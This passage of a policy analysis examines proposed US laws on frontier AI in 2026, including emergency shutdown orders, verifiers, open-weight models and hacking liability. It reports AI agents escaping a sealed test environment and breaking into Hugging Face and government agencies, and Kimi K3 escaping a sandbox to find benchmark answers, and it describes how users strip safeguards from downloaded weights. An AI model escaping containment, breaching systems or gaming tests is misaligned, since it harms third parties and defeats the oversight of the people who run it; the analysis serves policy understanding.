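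A verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the company uses only internally. It would send an assessment to the company and to Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would deal with any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was adequate. If the verifier believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill itself would not require a company to make the recommended fixes, but Commerce could write rules that did.

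Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that endorsed the Kill Switch Act, objected to leaving the release decision with developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI warned that a company with a strong incentive to release a risky model would do its own cost-benefit analysis before the release. It credited the sponsors, however, with letting the government halt a deployment afterwards.

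The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. King expects competition to keep verifiers good, since no company wants one that is slow or incompetent. But companies may also prefer a lenient one, as they sometimes do with financial auditors. The bill's main protection against leniency is that Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had assessed turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had spotted the problem, recommended adequate fixes and been ignored. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill makes verifiers immune from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe.

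### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to find a present or impending danger that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to be involved in one of these ways:

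- it gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could issue an order before the harm happens, which the Kill Switch Act would not allow. The Secretary could also tailor an order to particular users, purposes or safeguards, whereas the June letter had in effect cut off everyone. An order would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

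To act quickly, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer would get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. In that case, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem soon after the order. The longest timetable, in which the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, is as follows.

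| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

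A developer can speed this up by applying early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the order ends on day 38 unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but could renew a final order any number of times with a new finding each time.

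At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic had no such right in June. The Secretary would also have to state in the order the conditions for ending it, and lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. However, the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would preside over the hearing, so the department would be reviewing its own decision.

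Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days but would have no deadline for ruling. The court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a standard that gives officials considerable leeway.

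If a provisional order lapsed without a final one, a judge might never consider whether the Secretary had good grounds for it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and an equally short order under section 8 could end without any ordinary court review. The Center for American Progress had asked for guaranteed access to the courts, but the bill provides it only for final orders. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of any order, with the reasons for it, within three days. The public would have a right to see only final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions.

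Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who wilfully defied an order would face up to 10 years in prison.

### Limiting the President

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action with that purpose or effect would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This clause looks like a response to what Commerce did in June, when it used an existing law in place of one Congress had never written. A company could also more easily refuse an informal request like the one OpenAI received in late June, since it would know that officials had only one way to force it to comply on those grounds.

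But the clause covers only actions that officials take wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. A later Secretary could give the same reasons, deny that the danger was catastrophic, and argue that section 8 did not apply. A court might reject that argument, because the clause's coverage depends on officials' actual reasons for acting. Still, the bill gives officials a reason to understate a danger.

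The June shutdown would also have been harder to justify under section 8. Commerce would have needed to explain how Fable 5 could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage by giving hackers help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, had identified the same flaws would have been directly relevant.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

If OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the models, the FRONTIER Act would very probably have required it to report the breach. Agents that escape a sealed environment and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense, and the bill's exception for tests covers only deception. It would not matter that the main model was never meant for release.

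It is much less clear when the report would have been due. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If that was enough for a reasonable belief, Commerce would have heard more than a month before the attack. If the reporting period began with the server failure on 4 July, the deadline would have been 7 July, four days before the first break-in. OpenAI would presumably say that it understood the facts only on 20 July, when it connected its own alert with Hugging Face's announcement. The deadline would then have been 23 July, two days after the company told the public.

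Some evidence supports that last reading. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, so it plainly had not yet connected the intrusion to its own agents. But OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The bill's deadline depends on what a developer has learned, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time.

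The Kill Switch Act might not have required a report. It excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a benchmark. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached a real company's servers, especially because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not limit "other structured testing" in that way, so OpenAI would have the easier argument. The same problem would arise with Anthropic's four incidents. Lieu and Moran probably did not intend this. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

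The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would probably also rule out an emergency order, though that case is harder to judge. If the exclusion did not apply, the breach would easily qualify as loss of control, which requires no proof of damage.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem because the breach was the kind of event it covers, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below its threshold. Hugging Face had reported that the intruder accessed only limited internal data and some credentials, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

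The Secretary would have had to argue from what the agents might do next. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an agent that altered a popular one could have spread malicious code widely. During the attack, while hundreds of agents were loose on the internet, an official might have persuaded a deferential court that $1 billion in damage was a real possibility. But no official knew about the attack then. By the time OpenAI identified its models, the intrusion had been over for about a week and the company was cooperating, so it would have been hard to call any further damage imminent.

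A lower threshold would give officials more room to act, but it would also let them shut down models over smaller dangers. Officials acted in June on thin public evidence, so it is understandable that the sponsors set the threshold high. As a result, Commerce could not use section 8 against a series of break-ins that each did moderate harm, unless it could show that a far worse one was coming.

### Powers, money and the states

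The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce many reports but no subpoena power, which the Kill Switch Act would give to Homeland Security. An incident report would have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else Commerce later required by regulation. For very large developers, Commerce could order an extra assessment and see the verifier's unredacted work. It would have no comparable way to check a vague report from a smaller developer.

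Nearly all of this work would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions, with no budget, no special hiring powers and no Senate confirmation. The June draft had given broadly the same work to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The new bill does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary would start with no staff and have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modified models. Congress can fund an office later, and King would rather keep CAISI as a technical adviser than make it a regulator. But without money, there would be nobody competent to license the verifiers, and the Secretary would have little expert help in deciding whether a danger was catastrophic.

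The loudest objection to the Great American AI Act was that it would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models generally. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft "net-negative as written" for this reason, despite considering it the best federal framework yet proposed. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. According to King, Bullock then called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

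Even the narrower clause targets the main state laws on frontier models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Trahan and Obernolte argued that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. The California and New York laws are fairly similar, with shared definitions and differences mostly in deadlines and penalties, but the patchwork could get worse as more states legislate. In return, the bill lets state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

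ARI's objection about timing is harder to answer. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law and would never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed one with room for a client. So for up to six months, California might be unable to enforce its reporting rules while Commerce had no system to replace them. Delaying preemption until the federal duties begin would fix this and keep the single standard.

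ARI also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident to Commerce. But the bill would not protect an employee whose company found out and fired them. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

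## Open-weight models and the limits of control

Both July bills are based on the assumption that a developer can stop its model if ordered to. On 16 July 2026, a week before the sponsors introduced the bills, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with nearly three trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot said it would publish all the weights by 27 July. Until then, it could restrict or withdraw the model like any other online service. Once the weights were public, Moonshot would no longer be able to stop the model, and a government that wanted to control K3 would need a way to do so that didn't depend on the company.

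### The tests of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI tested K3 together while Moonshot was hosting it. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due for release, and updated it in August.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The model must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory that should be off limits, take over the program's flow, and finally run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been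 the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%, and that leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 came closer on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that no model had finished until Mythos Preview did in April. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

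These results are preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which favored those models in the comparison. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An ordinary customer would therefore have found K3 less capable than the American models but much more likely to comply with such requests.

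### A gap of months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

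Open-weight models are closer to frontier models in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. A developer that trains on the answers of American models cannot copy exploits that those models refuse to write. If so, the safeguards on hosted models keep attack skills out of rivals' training data as well as away from criminals.

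The advantage did not last long. Moonshot released the upgraded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. None of the networks had people defending it.

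Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Commerce restricted in June because of its hacking abilities. Less than five months after its release, anyone could download a model that did as well in these tests. That roughly fits the six-month gap David Sacks predicted in May. AISI concludes that open models have become more skilled, while their gap with closed models has stayed broadly the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

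Restricting a hosted model therefore buys time. How much that is worth depends on how many systems defenders repair before the equivalent download arrives.

### Why controls stop at the download

Hosted models run on computers controlled by the developer or a company working with it. Nearly all the measures in the June order, the export controls and the July bills depend on users' requests going to those computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights sends requests to their own machine instead.

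| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | The developer turns away anyone who is not on it | The model runs for anybody who has the file |
| Classifiers | They check each request and answer on the developer's servers | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can spot an attack and close the account | The developer sees nothing and has no account to close |
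| Training to refuse | It works until a user finds a jailbreak | The user can train the refusals away |
| New safeguards | They reach every user at once | They reach only users who choose to install them |
| Shutdown order | The developer stops the model | Each person running a copy would have to stop it |

Refusals are the only safeguard in the table that remains when someone downloads the weights, and AISI says that users can often reverse them easily. AISI's testers did not need to reverse them, because K3.1 Pro refused nothing and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused only a few tasks, which the testers got past by asking again. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

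Loss of control is also harder to deal with when it involves open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI could have shut down its own agents at any point in July, but if an agent running on a downloaded model broke into a company, only the person running it, or whoever supplied their computers, could shut it down.

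A developer can still influence what a model knows before publishing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not push the limits of freely available models. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's in-house tests on exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, but the published version still more than doubled the original K3's score. It scored slightly below its main open rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% on the same test.

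Filtering training data has an advantage over a classifier because nobody can switch it off. But much of hacking is skilled programming, which developers want their models to learn, and a determined user could presumably restore some of the missing material with further training.

### The case for publishing weights

Hugging Face, the best-known victim of the July break-ins, still argues for open models. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it distributes them, but its experience is still good evidence because hosted models had refused to help. A list of approved defenders would have solved this only if Hugging Face had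 already been on it.

AISI, which has no such commercial stake, lists many of the same benefits. Organisations can adapt an open-weight model to their own work and run it without sending data to its maker. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. No provider can change or withdraw the model once people depend on it, which is an advantage for businesses like those that lost Fable 5 overnight in June.

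Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, said Delangue's claim was overstated. The industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities," he told The Next Web, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

The two men may each be right about different kinds of software. A browser maker that finds a flaw can send the repair to most of its users within days, so a tool available to both attackers and defenders may well favour the defenders there. A hospital running old equipment benefits much less from the same tool. The Hugging Face incident also supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. The company needed a model that could read records of an attack, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that despite being months behind at carrying one out. Defenders who want to test their own systems would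 benefit more from a stronger model, but nothing in the incident shows that they need one with published weights.

Open-source advocates also object to licensing because it would favour a few large firms. The coalition that asked Trump in September to publish the White House framework made a version of this complaint. Open developers would find it especially hard to comply with a licence that lasts as long as the model is in use. A regulator would probably want the holder to monitor users, fix safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary. A company that publishes weights can promise none of this, so even a licence that looks neutral could amount to a ban on publishing them.

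Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative from China. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of the two Claude models it compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI agents doing ordinary coding, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers already have reasons to switch to Chinese models, and the risk that Washington might suspend an American model gives them another.

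This objection is strong against a ban on American open-weight releases, at least for now. The open-weight models that were best at hacking in the tests above are all Chinese, so an American ban would leave attackers with their best free tools while depriving American researchers of domestic ones. The objection would be weaker if an American developer wanted to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, because blocking that release would preserve some of the months of lead time that defenders now have. The objection also doesn't justify letting everyone use the strongest hosted models, which are still more capable than any model people can download.

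### Hosting, chips and customer checks

A government that cannot recall a model's weights may still be able to control the computers that run them. A model with three trillion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory even if each parameter takes up only half a byte. That is nearly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has, so most people who want to use such a model will rent computers from a cloud company or pay a service that already runs it. AISI tested open-weight models through providers other than the models' developers.

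Such a provider can do most of what the developer of a closed model can. It could run classifiers, keep records, close accounts and obey a shutdown order for its own servers. Governments could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Biden's 2023 executive order proposed something similar for foreigners who train large models on American machines. Extending this to people who only run models would be harder, since running a model takes far less computing power and looks much like other uses of rented servers.

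Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin, so a rule aimed at unusually large customers would miss an attacker who bought a few hours at a time. Criminals can use stolen accounts or rent from companies in countries without customer checks, and foreign intelligence services have their own computers. Smaller open models need much less hardware, so people can often run them without renting any. Customer checks would probably stop careless attackers and leave a record of some others, but they would do little against a foreign state.

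Officials could also order an American download site to remove a model. That would inconvenience honest users most, because anyone who already had a copy could upload it somewhere else.

Chip controls work more slowly. They can make the next model harder to train, but their only effect on a model that is already public is to limit how many copies someone can run at once. Companies can also evade them. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the export rules did not stop the company from building K3, though they may have slowed the work or raised its cost.

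### Published weights in the bills

The FRONTIER Act deals with published weights in more detail than the other proposals. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, making a model available for others to use, copy or modify counts as deploying it, and this includes publishing the weights. Releasing the weights of a model already on sale can also count as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model by the time it releases the weights.

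This is sensible, because testing a hosted model with classifiers reveals little about the safety of a copy without them. A developer that hosted a model first and published its weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did, could not rely on its first report alone. But no official would have to approve the release.

An emergency order could go further, because it may restrict particular "means or channels of access". The Secretary of Commerce could let a developer keep selling a hosted model but forbid it to publish the weights. This power would be useful in the days before a release, provided the Secretary could show an imminent catastrophic risk.

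The same power is much weaker once a model's weights have been published. An order automatically covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, along with later models trained largely on its outputs. But under a separate clause of the bill, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If a stranger had downloaded the weights a month earlier and altered them, the order would cover the altered model but would not bind the stranger. A website that kept distributing the weights for the developer might be acting in concert with it, but a cloud company running its own copy would have a good argument that it was not.

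The Secretary could issue a separate order against whoever altered the model, but only if that person or company was also a frontier developer. The bill's definition of that term is ambiguous. It counts the computing used in the original training together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a university that makes small changes to a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer, with the associated reporting duties. On the other, the university is exempt, but so is a company that fine-tunes the same model for hacking. Open-source developers would object to the first reading and security officials to the second, so the sponsors would do well to clarify the definition in the bill.

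Open-weight models could also limit officials' power over hosted ones. One ground for an emergency order is that a model gives help that is "not publicly available" with a weapon, including a cyber weapon. Anthropic could now argue that much of the help Mythos 5 gives is public, because K3.1 Pro performs comparably and anyone can download it. The government would point to another clause, which excludes the risk from information only if people can already find it in "a source other than a foundation model". That wording suggests the sponsors did not want the availability of one dangerous model to justify another. If a court took Anthropic's side, every open release would weaken the Secretary's power over hosted models of the same strength.

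Other federal measures mostly leave out open weights. Lieu's Kill Switch Act does not cover them. A company that both hosted and published a model would have to switch off the hosted version, which it can monitor, while downloaded copies kept running. The Next Web reports that the unpublished White House framework does not cover open-source models either. The omissions are understandable, since neither scheme has an obvious way to deal with copies, but they mean that open-weight releases, which nobody can undo, get the least scrutiny.

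Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill is an exception, because its testing requirement also covers open-source releases. The requirement applies before the weights are public, when a government has the most influence, but it would have been hard to enforce against Moonshot. The weights for K3 were still on the company's servers when the two institutes published their findings, and neither government had a practical way to stop a firm in Beijing from releasing them.

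## Blocking powers and liability in Congress, September and October 2026

In September and October 2026, members of Congress proposed two ways to hold AI developers accountable for their models. Some wanted central control. Three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and a group of Democrats proposed a board in the Commerce Department that would get each frontier model 45 days before release. Other members wanted to leave the release decision with companies but make them liable, in some cases criminally, when their agents broke into other people's computers. Congress passed none of these bills before the November election.

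### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The three negotiators were well placed to pass a bill. John Thune, the majority leader, largely controls what the Senate votes on. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that houses CAISI. Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. The negotiators published no text, so the public learned the terms from a Reuters report whose sources were Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report.

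The draft would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how far the blocking power should go, and they were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

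Under that demand for proof, an official would be acting more like a licensing agency, asking before a release whether the developer had been careful enough. Courts applying a duty of care usually ask that question after someone has been hurt. The draft could also have gone further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that depended on how the senators defined "unsafe".

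The bill probably would not have covered the summer's break-ins. Cruz wrote on X that he, Klobuchar and Thune were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and an agent that steals credentials from a software company poses neither. Klobuchar set a broader condition, saying that any agreement should make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

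### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

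Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying publicly backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) overstates the letter's influence by crediting it with uniting three senators behind one bill. Thune and Klobuchar had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Cruz had scheduled and then cancelled a committee session before the August recess. Coxon's posts made the talks more urgent, and two days later Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bill might appear as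 early as the following week.

The attention also drew opposition. Trump, who had called the issue a "hoax", wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could police themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

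### Why the talks stalled

The senators disagreed about two connected questions, who should run the safety tests and whether federal law should preempt state laws. Cruz wanted a federal law to replace what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Many Democrats would accept that only if the federal law was strong. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations, but she publicly opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption by a weak standard, and she wanted independent testing.

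Advocacy groups pushed Democrats to hold out for more. On 16 September ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate with three minimum demands. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They wanted independent auditors to examine models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which would cover the unreleased models behind most of the break-ins. They also wanted states to stay free to pass stronger laws.

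The last demand left little room for a deal because Cruz wanted preemption, and a federal minimum that any state could exceed would not have given it to him. A bill strict enough for Cantwell and the coalition would also have had to pass a Republican Senate while Trump opposed any new restrictions. Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote and pointed to other priorities.

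Not every Republican agreed with Trump. Josh Hawley was working with Richard Blumenthal to press the leadership for a vote on their 2025 testing bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but thought the industry should write the first rules and Congress could later put some of them into law.

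By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated" and that his committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the talks, so industry resistance alone does not explain the failure.

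### The AI Safety Board bill

That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting, and Cruz did.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out the main terms. An AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

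Warner's bill would require access for a period 50% longer than the voluntary one in Trump's June order. Roll Call doesn't mention a power to veto a release, though a board that can enforce its own standards might not need one.

The 30-day reporting deadline is weak. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia, and a company that waited as long to tell the board could still meet the deadline. California and New York set much shorter deadlines, but for far fewer kinds of event.

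Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His own draft would have given officials a blocking power, so he presumably objected more to the lack of a check on that authority than to the authority itself. That was a reasonable worry after the export controls on Anthropic in June. He also said that any federal standard had to deal with state laws and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". This last complaint is harder to credit, since he had been negotiating for weeks over a text that nobody outside the talks could read.

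Warner called his bill "as pared down as possible". His co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves. AI executives were at the White House that day, signing a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). One senator objected to the bill, but nobody counted how many of the other 99 would have voted for it.

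### Lawfare's warning about "cybersecurity"

By the end of September, the bills before Congress differed widely on who would have power over frontier models. Lieu and Moran proposed giving it to the Department of Homeland Security, while Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Department of Commerce and private verifiers. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had introduced another "kill switch" bill that would have left private companies in control of the switch, but the Senate blocked it in mid-September.

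*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026), published in Lawfare, welcomed the activity but warned that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". The June order shows how this can happen. Once officials had defined the danger as hacking, it seemed natural to let the NSA decide which models counted and to classify the test, though neither decision follows from the danger. The NSA's knowledge of hacking does not settle how long customers should wait for a model or whether a company should see the evidence against it.

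Trahan had a similar concern. She said AI safety belonged in Commerce, where the public could see it, and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". But putting the work in Commerce does not guarantee openness. Lutnick was running the department when he sent Anthropic a private letter in June.

The word can also narrow a law too much. A bill about hacking might not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a law resulting from the Senate talks, as Cruz described them, might have left out hacking. Either way, members would still have to decide which harms justify stopping a release.

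### Hacking law and intent

On 30 September Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. By then, the known targets included the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on events involving OpenAI that summer, the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

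The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the accused knew, at the time of the intrusion, why the access was not allowed.

Proving that a company knew about a break-in is usually easy when an employee hacks a rival's network for the company's benefit, because the employee knows what is happening and a court can attribute that knowledge to the employer. An AI agent is not a person in law, so a court has no guilty mind to attribute, and the prosecutor has to find a human who knew. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic recognised their agents' break-ins only after they were over.

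The CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. It therefore works well when a criminal uses an agent as a tool. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the hearing about a case in which an AI model steered an attacker towards a water utility's control network, and more than 2,800 attempts to use credentials there followed. A prosecutor in that case would have a human intruder to charge. However, Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to a CFAA charge for the developers' incidents.

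Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents another one is at least "knowing". The argument has some moral force but probably stretches the statute too far. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash without knowing about any particular crash, and the guidance concerns knowledge of the particular intrusion. The timing also weakens the argument, because most of the cases that OpenAI disclosed that autumn dated from May or June, before anyone outside the company had heard of the problem. Kajunju's point is stronger against anyone who ran similar tests afterwards with an open internet connection. The British institute's agents began attacking real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement.

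### The AI Agent Accountability Act

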